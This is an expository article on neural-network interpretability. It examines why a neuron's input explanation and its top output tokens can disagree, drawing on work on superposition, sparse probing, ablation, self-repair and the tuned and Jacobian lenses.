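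Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied a simple reversal of this kind. Their prompts label a sentence like "This movie is good" as positive, then give the label "Negative" and repeat the sentence without its last word. The model should complete it with "bad". They used 200 word pairs for each kind of prompt, and after every attention and MLP layer they measured the logit of the opposite word minus that of the original.

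In GPT-2, the attention layers mostly favoured the original word, while the MLP layers mostly favoured its opposite. Successful and unsuccessful cases began to diverge around layer 6, and MLP layers 8 and 9 contributed heavily to the change. This is fairly direct evidence that MLP layers can promote "bad" in text that has just called something good.

Nguyen and colleagues found an attention head in layer 7 that carries the label "Negative" to the last position, where MLP layers 8 and 9 use it and promote a negative word. So these layers don't necessarily turn "good" into its opposite by themselves, and an explanation of their input that included the label would match their output. In Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, attention seems to play a larger part in the change, so the split between attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 isn't general.

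The study examined layers, attention heads and learned features, but didn't identify any individual neurons that make the switch. It is therefore still unknown whether a particular neuron fires on praise and promotes criticism.

A researcher who suspects that the neuron responds to a cue for a change of mood can edit only that cue, for example by replacing "but" with "and" or the label "Negative" with "Positive", and run the model again. If the neuron's activation drops sharply, the cue belongs in the input explanation. If the activation hardly changes, the neuron is responding to the sad passage itself, and the researcher has to check "grateful" with the usual test for next-word prediction.

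### Are there documented emotional cases?

Most of the opposites documented in real neurons are modest, such as singular and plural verbs or the east and west coasts of the United States. None of these studies describes a single neuron that fires on sad text and promotes happy words, and none counts how many neurons have emotionally opposite input and output descriptions.

A feature whose input explanation and top tokens simply don't match could easily be mistaken for one that promotes the opposite of what it detects. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, has a page on an SAE feature whose input explanation is "negative connotations or sentiments in descriptions". Its highest-scoring tokens include "unknown", "charging", "yd" and "lod". These don't match the explanation, but nothing in the list is cheerful. The highest scores are about 0.06 and the lowest about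 −0.07, with no visible theme at either end, so the list may be of little use for understanding what the feature does.

Someone could look for real emotional cases by searching the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues published for sadness or grief. Each matching neuron's output vector would show which tokens it promotes and which it suppresses. The neurons worth studying would be those that promote happy words and suppress sad ones.

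## Can superposition produce the mismatch?

A neuron that fires on grief and promotes "smile" might be doing two unrelated jobs. The input explanation would then describe one job and the token list the other. Superposition would explain why a model uses one neuron for both. If the model represents more features than it has neurons, it can't give each feature its own neuron.

Discussions of superposition often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

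- The residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.
- A single neuron serves several features.
- An MLP layer computes new features from overlapping ones, using neurons that it shares among many computations.

The first claim is almost certainly true at the output end of a model, at least if we count tokens as features. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 unembedding vectors in only 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular.

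A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated topics, even if no directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents grief as (1, 1) and tax law as (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both topics. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

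### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. One experiment used five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the model kept four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

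For example, in an idealized pentagon, the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with a value of 1, its own readout is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU sets the other four readouts to zero and reduces the active feature's readout to 0.69, so the model recovers the right feature but with a reduced value.

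The scheme fails when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. Each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so both disappear. The feature between them has a readout of 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, although it isn't active. If each feature is active 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 8 percent of inputs have two or more active features, so these errors are rare enough to be tolerable. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with more overlap as features become sparser. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a newer analysis of the toy model, directions have to overlap only once the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

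Real models have many more than two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlap between any two features can be small.

Even a small overlap could produce a misleading token list. Suppose a neuron writes a feature that has nothing to do with cheerfulness, but whose direction has a cosine of 0.15 with "smile". In Llama-3.1-8B that would be about twice the noise floor, and "smile" could easily top the list. Training should work against large overlaps, though, because whenever the neuron raises the logit for "smile" where the word doesn't belong, the resulting error pushes the neuron's output vector away from "smile". Accidental overlap therefore more plausibly explains a cosine of 0.15 than one of 0.5.

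### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features and reads them back, whereas an MLP layer has to compute new ones, such as "the name is Michael Jordan" from "the first name is Michael" and "the surname is Jordan". A single ReLU neuron can do this by acting as an AND gate. If each input is 0 or 1, ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. But a model would soon run out of neurons if it used a separate one for every useful pair.

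Two theoretical papers from 2024 show how a layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, as Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both inputs in a pair shows whether both are active. Other inputs will also activate some of these neurons, but these false contributions are small on average if few inputs are active at once.

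Adler and Shavit designed a network that computes a chosen list of ANDs. Its results are exact after rounding, so such layers can be stacked without accumulating errors.

| Construction | What it computes | Neurons, ignoring constants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one coordinate per input | All ANDs of two among d inputs | log⁸ d / ε² | At most ε for each AND |
| Hänni and colleagues, overlapping inputs | The same | √d / ε², times further logarithms | At most ε for each AND |
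| Adler and Shavit, overlapping inputs | A chosen list of n ANDs | √n × log n | None after rounding, with at most two inputs active |

For a list of one million ANDs, the formula in the last row gives about 20,000 neurons instead of a million. Adler and Shavit also proved that a network of fixed depth and precision that can handle any such list needs at least about √(n log n) neurons, or roughly 4,500 here. Storing the results takes only a number of dimensions proportional to log n, and log n is about 20 here. So a layer can share neurons among computations, but it can't pack computations nearly as tightly as stored features.

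These formulas leave out constants that could be large, and they describe what happens as the numbers grow without limit. For a million inputs, log⁸ d is about 25 billion, far more neurons than any layer has. Mathematicians also chose the weights in these constructions, so the constructions can't show that training finds anything similar.

Superposition sometimes produces the mismatch in small trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a pattern in its weights in which a feature can excite an unrelated output through one neuron, while a second neuron inhibits that output wherever the excitation would do harm. Someone who read only the first neuron's output weights would list the unrelated output among the things it promotes, although the network as a whole doesn't promote that output in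 those cases.

Whether a network learns shared computation can depend on how training penalizes errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features separately. When the penalty was the squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When it was the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more, the network handled all of them, though its outputs were somewhat too small. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models are trained with a different penalty and task, so neither result transfers directly to them.

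### How a minor part of the output can fill the list

Suppose a neuron's output vector has two parts:

w_out = 0.8a + 0.6b

Here a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, so w_out has length 1 too. Let a be a direction that later layers use to track a death in the story, and let b point towards words for smiling. Since 0.8² = 0.64, a accounts for 64 percent of the squared length of w_out.

The output-token list depends on how closely each part aligns with the tokens' unembedding vectors. Suppose the unembedding vector closest to a has a cosine of only 0.05 with it, because no single word stands for what a represents, while the vector for "smile" has a cosine of 0.7 with b. For simplicity, assume each of these two vectors is perpendicular to the other part.

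- The best token for a scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- The token "smile" scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The list of top output tokens therefore shows only b, the smaller part of the neuron's output. If the neuron fires on text about death, its input explanation matches a, the larger part, but disagrees with the list.

The part that fills the list can be much smaller than this. If b has a weight of 0.2, it makes up 4 percent of the squared length and a makes up the other 96 percent. "Smile" still scores 0.14, against 0.05 for the best token from a. A score of 0.14 is twice the noise floor in Llama-3.1-8B, so the list would pass the check against random vectors even though it describes only 4 percent of the output. The list correctly shows the neuron's direct effect on the logits, but how much it misses depends on what later layers do with a.

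Something similar can happen when a neuron reads two features. Suppose its reading vector is 0.8 times a grief direction plus 0.6 times a celebration direction. A eulogy with a grief value of 3 gives 2.4, while a wedding speech with a celebration value of 5 gives 3. If celebration tends to reach higher values, the top excerpts may all be about weddings, even though grief has the larger weight.

A plain neuron with two jobs writes both a and b every time it fires. If b is useful for weddings and a for eulogies, then the neuron also gives eulogies an unwanted push towards "smile", a problem that the two descriptions don't show. Other neurons have to cancel this push, or it remains as interference, much as in the absolute-value network.

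Gated neurons can partly avoid the mismatch because their activation can be negative. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it that fires positively on comparisons in computer code and on text about positive and negative numbers. It then promotes closing brackets, dashes, and words such as "negative" and "positive". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", it fires negatively and more strongly, and promotes words such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". The neuron uses opposite directions of the same output vector in the two cases, and the promoted words fit the text in both.

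### Shared neurons in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that neurons in language models share features. The paper studies seven Pythia models, which have no gates and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to detect a feature from at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have its own neuron, but if several are needed, the model may be spreading the feature across them.

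"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to either word when paired with a different one. Many single neurons separated a term from such pairs almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 excerpts that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". An input explanation based on those excerpts would name none of the English phrases.

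For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer. Each neuron also fired on other things, sometimes more strongly, but those other things differed between the neurons. The sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. They believe this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. It shows that the three neurons together carry the information, but not that later layers use their sum.

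Such sharing seems most common in early layers. In toy models, neurons that pick out rare features from overlapping ones have large reading vectors and strongly negative biases. In the language models, this combination was most noticeable in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. Middle layers contained neurons that appeared to represent a single feature, such as French text. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. Other languages were almost unaffected.

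Output-token lists are also least reliable in early layers, where superposition seems strongest. This makes it hardest to tell there whether a strange list appears because several features share the neuron or because the list doesn't describe the neuron's output.

A team at Google DeepMind investigated how a model uses its early MLP layers to look up facts. For athletes with two-token names, they narrowed the lookup to MLP layers 2 to 6 of a pretrained model. These five layers alone were enough to classify an athlete's sport as baseball, basketball or American football with 86 percent accuracy.

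Three tests gave evidence against their first hypothesis, which was that many neurons each act as AND gates for several athletes' names and each output all the facts the model has stored about those athletes. If this were true, the layer would be computing in superposition in a fairly simple way.

- Blocking the connections between the five layers made the answers noticeably worse, so the layers don't all work directly from the names.
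- The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and ablated neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Only two facts, both of them years, shared many of the same neurons.
- For neurons with a direct effect on the answer, the team measured how much more strongly each responded to a full name than its responses to the separate parts would predict. At the median, the neuron's own activation function produced only about 23 percent of this extra response. Earlier layers had already produced most of it.

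Their second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers then look up. Scrambling might help because, before any MLP layer acts, the stream holds roughly the vector for the first name plus the vector for the surname. For any reading vector, the dot products for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" then have the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If a neuron's dot product is 2 for each of the two basketball players, it must be at least 2 for one of the two invented names. The strict version of this hypothesis failed, because information about the sport built up fairly smoothly across the layers instead of appearing only after the scrambling. A weaker version fits the evidence but is hard to test.

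The lookup was spread across many neurons, but one neuron in layer 5 stood out. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it fires more strongly on the baseball player 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its reading and output vectors have a cosine of 0.46, so it partly strengthens a signal for baseball that is already in the stream. It also does more than that, because it still fired more strongly on the baseball player 83 percent of the time after the team removed the parts of its reading vector that pick up this signal.

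On Wikipedia text, the same neuron fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in a passage about football goalkeeping. An input explanation based on those excerpts would have little to do with baseball. The neuron seems to serve several features, but the team didn't investigate this in detail. One reader of their post pointed out that "goal" in this sense suggests soccer rather than American football, which the neuron suppresses. Inputs that seem unrelated may therefore have something in common.

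### Splitting a neuron into channels

These studies looked for known features in neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues went the other way and split a neuron's weights into parts without choosing the features first. Their method, ROTATE, takes one of the neuron's vectors w and searches for a direction v, called a vocabulary channel, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −λ ln(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

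K is the kurtosis of v's scores across the vocabulary, minus 3, so a bell curve gives zero. The first term rewards directions that single out a few tokens, and the rest penalizes directions that point away from w. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and the researchers tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. After finding a channel, they exclude the tokens that stood out in it and search again, 50 times per vector. The method needs no text, although they later used text to help describe the channels.

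They scored the channels of 100 random neurons per layer for faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of channel descriptions that passed the sentence-writing test reported earlier for ROTATE. To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched the stream vector there. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons.

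The comparison uses the SAE features closest to each neuron's weights in place of channels. Each cell gives faithfulness, then completeness, in percent.

| Parts of the neuron | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71 / 55 | 58 / 49 | 46 / 55 | 47 / 60 |
| SAE features, described in the same way | 49 / 40 | 46 / 40 | 34 / 36 | 37 / 42 |
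| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 45 / 44 | 41 / 41 | 33 / 42 | 35 / 49 |
| Chance | 25 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 17 / 20 | 24 / 20 |

ROTATE did better than the SAE features everywhere, but more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The completeness evaluation covers only the gate vectors and each neuron's 1,000 strongest activations among 2 million tokens, so it leaves out nearly all of the activation range.

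Next they removed channels from the weights. On the input side, they assigned each of the 1,000 strongest examples to its best-matching channel and then subtracted one channel from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on the examples assigned to that channel and hardly changed on the others. We would expect this if different channels respond to different texts.

On the output side, every channel contributes whenever the neuron fires, so the researchers needed another test. They gave the model a prompt that makes it copy words such as "cat" and "hello", put an enlarged copy of the neuron's output vector where the next word would go, and recorded what the model wrote. Subtracting a channel from the vector reduced the share of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 percent. Subtracting a different channel raised the share by 14 to 24 percent on average, with large variation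 between cases. The output vector therefore contains several separately removable parts that the model can turn into words. But the researchers inserted the vector before the first layer, at up to 400 times its normal size, so the test doesn't measure what the neuron promotes in ordinary text.

One of their examples looks a lot like the mismatch. A neuron in layer 18 of Gemma has reading channels for riding ("ride", "bike", "horseback") and for animals such as donkeys and horses. One of its output channels suppresses riding words, and another promotes "mother", "father" and "parent". An input explanation could correctly mention riding while the list of top output tokens correctly shows words for parents. We can't tell from the weights alone whether the neuron has two separate functions or whether promoting words for parents somehow helps predict text about riding.

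### Would arbitrary vectors have channels too?

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors, so finding 50 parts doesn't prove that training put them there. ROTATE can turn the neuron's vector, w, into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty for pointing away from w keeps a channel close to the neuron.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty isn't strong enough to rule out accidental channels. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a random vector w gives token scores with a standard deviation of 1/64. If v starts at w and tilts towards a token perpendicular to w until the cosine between v and the token is 0.5, the cosine between v and w drops from 1 to 0.87, which adds 0.13 to the loss. The token now scores 32 standard deviations above the mean, which alone raises K from 0 to about 32⁴/128,000 = 8.2. Even with λ = 0.1, the reward lowers the loss by 0.1 × ln(9.2)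 = 0.22, so the loss falls overall even though the token had nothing to do with w. ROTATE could therefore probably find sharp-looking channels in random vectors too.

One of the paper's results fits this worry. For 20 of Gemma's gate vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's ordinary vocabulary projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what randomly chosen tokens would give. They take this as a sign that channels reveal tokens the ordinary list hides, but we would see the same result if the search itself had introduced many of the tokens.

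The paper's controls address other questions. ROTATE found much the same channels from four different random starting points, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching ones. So the channels don't depend much on the starting point, but a random vector might also give the same channels each time. Cutting the ordinary token list into groups of 50 gave a faithfulness of 10 percent and a completeness of 4 percent, both below chance, so ROTATE does more than re-sort that list. The rise in kurtosis during training doesn't settle the question either, because that comparison used whole output vectors, not the channels ROTATE would find in them. The 50 channels together reconstruct a neuron's vector closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss rewards every channel for resembling that vector.

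The faithfulness scores are better evidence, because descriptions of a neuron's own channels predicted its activations much better than chance. They aren't conclusive, though, because a language model wrote those descriptions partly from text that matched the channel, and text that matches a direction close to w will tend to match w too, whether or not w is random. The input ablations are harder to explain as the result of an arbitrary split. If someone split a vector arbitrarily, most texts would probably lie partly along several of the pieces, and removing one piece would weaken many activations a little. Avrahamy and colleagues found instead that removing a channel switched off some activations and left the rest intact.

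A direct control would be to run ROTATE on random vectors and on neurons from an untrained model, then apply the same tests to the resulting channels. The paper doesn't seem to report either control.

ROTATE also couldn't settle the two-component example. It searches only for directions that single out tokens, and Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out parts of the computation that don't line up with the vocabulary. It might find b, the part that points towards "smile", but it couldn't identify a, the larger part that no word describes.

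### One rule or two jobs?

Superposition can produce a mismatch, but a neuron that follows one clear rule can also show a mismatch, so it is weak evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Their output raises the scores of most capitalized words, with "Finally" and "However" near the top, and lowers those of most lowercase words. "Full stops" and "Finally" are unrelated as topics, but both fit a neuron whose single job is to help predict the start of the next sentence.

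Several channels don't prove that a neuron represents several features, either. A neuron in layer 18 of Llama has reading channels for instructions, loyalty and control, and output channels for "follow", "orders" and "submission". These could all belong to one broad feature, such as obedience.

We could find out which case applies to the grief neuron by removing only the "smile" part of its output vector and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next word on different texts. If predictions get worse on eulogies, that part of the output helps there, and the neuron may have a single rule that links grief to smiles. If they get worse only on unrelated text that also activates the neuron, such as wedding speeches, the neuron has at least two functions, and "smile" is a side effect when it fires on grief. None of these studies ran this test on a neuron whose two descriptions disagree.

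## What do later layers do with a neuron's output?

An output-token list describes a neuron's direct effect, which is how its output would change the logits if no later layer reacted to it. Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later layers also read its output from the residual stream. They may respond by raising the logits of other words, by removing what the neuron wrote, or not at all. The neuron's total effect is the change in the logits after these responses. If the grief neuron's total effect is to promote words like "sorrow", its output fits its input explanation, even though "smile" tops its list.

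### A small example

Suppose the grief neuron fires on a eulogy. Its output raises the logit of "smile" by 0.5 and doesn't change the logit of "sorrow". This output activates a neuron a few layers later, whose own output lowers the logit of "smile" by 0.4 and raises that of "sorrow" by 1.

| | Change in "smile" | Change in "sorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the grief neuron | +0.5 | 0 |
| Reaction of the later neuron | −0.4 | +1.0 |
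| Total effect of the grief neuron | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The odds of "sorrow" against an unaffected word rise by a factor of 2.7, while the odds of "smile" rise by only about 11 percent. The output-token list correctly shows the first row, but the last row shows the effect on the model's prediction.

Researchers can distinguish a neuron's direct effect on the logits from its total effect by running the model again with the neuron ablated. The change in the logits is the total effect if every later layer recomputes its output, and the direct effect if the later layers are held at their outputs from the original run.

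A neuron has one output-token list, but its total effect can be different on every text. For example, the later neuron might fire only if the stream also contains evidence of a funeral. It would then fire on a eulogy but not on a review of a sad film, where the grief neuron would simply promote "smile".

### Erasure and self-repair

Later layers sometimes remove what an earlier component wrote. A 2023 study of GELU-4L, a small four-layer model, found attention heads that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. This can mislead anyone who adds up direct effects. Suppose a neuron raises the score of "smile" by 2 and a later head lowers it by 1.6. Both contributions are large, but the score rises by only 0.4 overall.

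The neuron's total effect on "smile" is either 2 or 0.4, depending on why the head subtracts 1.6. If the head reads the neuron's output and removes most of it, ablating the neuron also stops the removal, so "smile" drops by only 0.4. If the head would have subtracted 1.6 anyway, ablating the neuron lowers "smile" by the full 2. The direct effects are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to rerun the later layers with the neuron ablated to tell which case applies.

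Ablation has its own complication, called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed one component of a model, later components partly made up for the loss. For example, a neuron might raise "smile" by 0.5 and also keep a later neuron switched off. When a researcher ablates the first neuron, the later one switches on and adds 0.3. The measured loss is then only 0.2, even though the first neuron contributed 0.5 in the original run.

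A total effect much smaller than the direct effect can therefore come from erasure or self-repair, but only erasure means that the output-token list overstates what the neuron did in the original run. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the activity of later components in the original and ablated runs. In erasure, a component that was active in the original run becomes inactive after the ablation, whereas in self-repair an inactive component becomes active.

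### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Every neuron changes the length of the stream vector, which changes the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose the stream vector has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The length grows to about 10.01, and all the logits shrink by roughly 0.1 percent, which hardly matters. If the neuron adds a vector of length 5 instead, the length grows to about 11.2 and the logits shrink by about 11 percent.

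The entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium works this way, making the model less confident without promoting any particular word. Training could favour such a neuron because a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues reported confidence-regulating neurons in several other models. They also described neurons that shift the prediction towards or away from common words.

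An input explanation for one of these neurons might be "places where the next word is hard to guess". No output token would match it, and a better reading of the output vector wouldn't help. A researcher can identify such a neuron by ablating it twice, once normally and once with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. If the effect disappears in the second case, the neuron acts through the normalisation.

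### From the tuned lens to the Jacobian lens

Ablation measures a neuron's total effect on one text at a time. Other methods are meant to correct the token list so that it reflects what later layers usually do to a vector.

The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate translator for each layer, trained to turn the stream vector at that layer into the model's final prediction. It predicts the output better than plain vocabulary projection does, but it may be of little use for neurons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, compared the two methods in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the translators left directions almost unchanged, and nearly all of their advantage came from a constant that they add regardless of the input. That constant contains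 no information about a particular neuron, so for a neuron in these layers, the tuned lens would give much the same output-token list as the projection.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which they derive from the model's own later layers. The idea follows from the way layers add to the stream. Call the stream vector after some layer h, and call everything that later layers add at the same position r(h). The final stream vector is then:

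final = h + r(h)

If we add a small vector d to h, the final vector changes by d itself plus the change in r. For small changes, the change in r is approximately R d, where R is a matrix of derivatives that records how much each coordinate of r changes per unit of change in each coordinate of h. The whole change is therefore about J d, with J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. J is called the Jacobian. Applied to a neuron's output vector, and then multiplied by the unembedding W_U, it gives:

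W_U J w_out = W_U w_out + W_U R w_out

The first term on the right is the ordinary vocabulary projection, which is the direct effect per unit of activation. The second is a linear estimate of how later layers respond. In the grief example, the first term is 0.5 for "smile" and 0 for "sorrow", and the second is −0.4 for "smile" and 1 for "sorrow". The total effect is the sum of the two terms, 0.1 for "smile" and 1 for "sorrow".

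R differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average. For each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream vector at that position or any later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read a stream vector h, one computes W_U J_ℓ h, with the final normalisation applied before the unembedding, and ranks the tokens. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one block short of the end, because the last block sometimes added noise.)

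Vocabulary projection is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Unlike vocabulary projection, the Jacobian lens accounts for how later layers respond to the vector on average. It also includes the vector's effects at later positions, so a token can rank highly because the vector makes the model likely to produce it several words later.

### Where the lens gives readable words

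The study numbers layers by their depth as a percentage of the model, and agreement between the two methods depends heavily on that depth. The last column of the table gives the average cosine between the directions that the Jacobian lens and the projection assign to the same token.

| Depth | What the Jacobian lens shows | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Mostly noise | Near 0 |
| About 38 to 58% | Concepts that the projection largely misses | Rises to about 0.7 |
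| About 62 to 92% | Concepts that the projection increasingly shows too | Continues to rise |
| Last few layers | The predicted next token | Close to 1 |

For neurons near the end of the model, the ordinary output-token list should be a good guide to the average total effect. In the first third of the model, the direction that directly raises "smile" is almost perpendicular to the direction that raises it on average once later layers' effects are included. An early neuron whose output vector points at "smile" may therefore have very little total effect on that word.

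The Jacobian lens doesn't give a better list in the first third of the layers, where its scores follow something close to a bell curve and no tokens stand out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether early layers contain nothing that words could describe or whether averaging over so many later layers blurs what is there. The lens is most useful in the first part of the middle band of layers, where it shows readable words and the projection mostly doesn't.

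For example, on a prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", the lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The projection gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 percent depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent onwards and mostly skips the intermediate step, because it is trained to match the final answer.

The researchers also built six sets of prompts whose intermediate concept they knew in advance. The Jacobian lens was the most reliable method at ranking that concept highest on all six, though its lead over the projection was modest on two. On prompts requiring several steps of reasoning, ablating the lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other methods. They say plain projection still captures much of the same content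 and remains useful in practice.

An independent article, *J-Space* (2026), repeated the comparison on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. With the projection, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This result agrees with those from Claude, but it comes from a single prompt.

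### Words that the model uses without saying them

A word in a token list may be an intermediate step in the model's computation rather than a word it is about to output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the stream with an equally strong "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

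A neuron that writes "spider" on this prompt would accurately have "spider" at the top of its output-token list, but its total effect would be to promote "8". The list would seem wrong to someone who looked only at the model's prediction, and it wouldn't show that later layers use "spider" to promote "8".

This happens fairly reliably when the model needs an intermediate concept. On 50 prompts that each require two steps, swapping the intermediate concept made the answer that fits the new concept the top prediction in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap also took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is some evidence that the "spider" direction doesn't merely contain a bit of "8".

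The same written word can promote different tokens on different prompts. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", prompts about the capital, the language and the continent produced "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. So no fixed list of tokens could describe the total effect of writing "France".

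Sometimes the effect even has the opposite sign, so that removing a concept's direction makes the model more likely to name that concept. In another experiment, a sentence implied a concept such as France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either that country or a different one. After the researchers removed the "France" direction between 38 and 54 percent of the way through the model, it could still name France when asked to, but when asked for another country it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing the direction of a different concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect. Removing the "France" direction between 75 and 92 percent of the way through instead made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

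A component that writes "France" in the middle of the model could help the model avoid the word, while writing it near the end makes the word more likely. If a neuron fires on instructions to avoid a topic and promotes words about that topic, later layers may need those words to suppress the topic.

The effect can also come much later in the text. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in it, and added the "lightning" direction to the stream while the model read the question. The model later reported a thought about lightning, but this didn't make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. Measuring the neuron's effect only on the next token would miss such a delay.

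All of these experiments changed the stream along lens directions, usually at many positions and in several layers at once. A single neuron's output is much smaller and rarely lines up as closely with one word. The experiments therefore show what later layers can do with a word written to the stream, but not how often they do it with one neuron's output.

### The part of an output that no word describes

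No word describes the larger part of the example output vector in the section on superposition. That section did not explain what later layers do with that part, but a related experiment on whole concepts gives some idea.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the stream just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part describable in words, which up to 16 lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The describable part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then used each part, at the same strength, to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The describable part brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

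For this task, the model relied almost entirely on the small part that corresponds to words, which supports reading outputs as tokens. Other tasks depend on the rest. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information it needed to do so must have been somewhere the replacement didn't affect.

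A neuron's output could therefore strongly affect grammar or style even if its list of top tokens shows only a minor part of that output. The list would then look unrelated to the input explanation, and correcting it for the average response of later layers wouldn't necessarily help.

### How strongly the next layer reacts to one neuron

Whether later layers pick up a single neuron's output depends partly on their weights. The researchers fed individual directions of length 1 into the next MLP layer and divided the length of each output by the typical output length for a random direction. For lens directions, this ratio was near 1 in early layers and rose to about 10 in the middle of the model, but for the output vectors of neurons in the preceding layer, it stayed near 1 throughout.

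The next MLP layer typically reacts to one neuron's output about as strongly as to a random vector of the same length. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that far more components read from and write to the lens directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the model.

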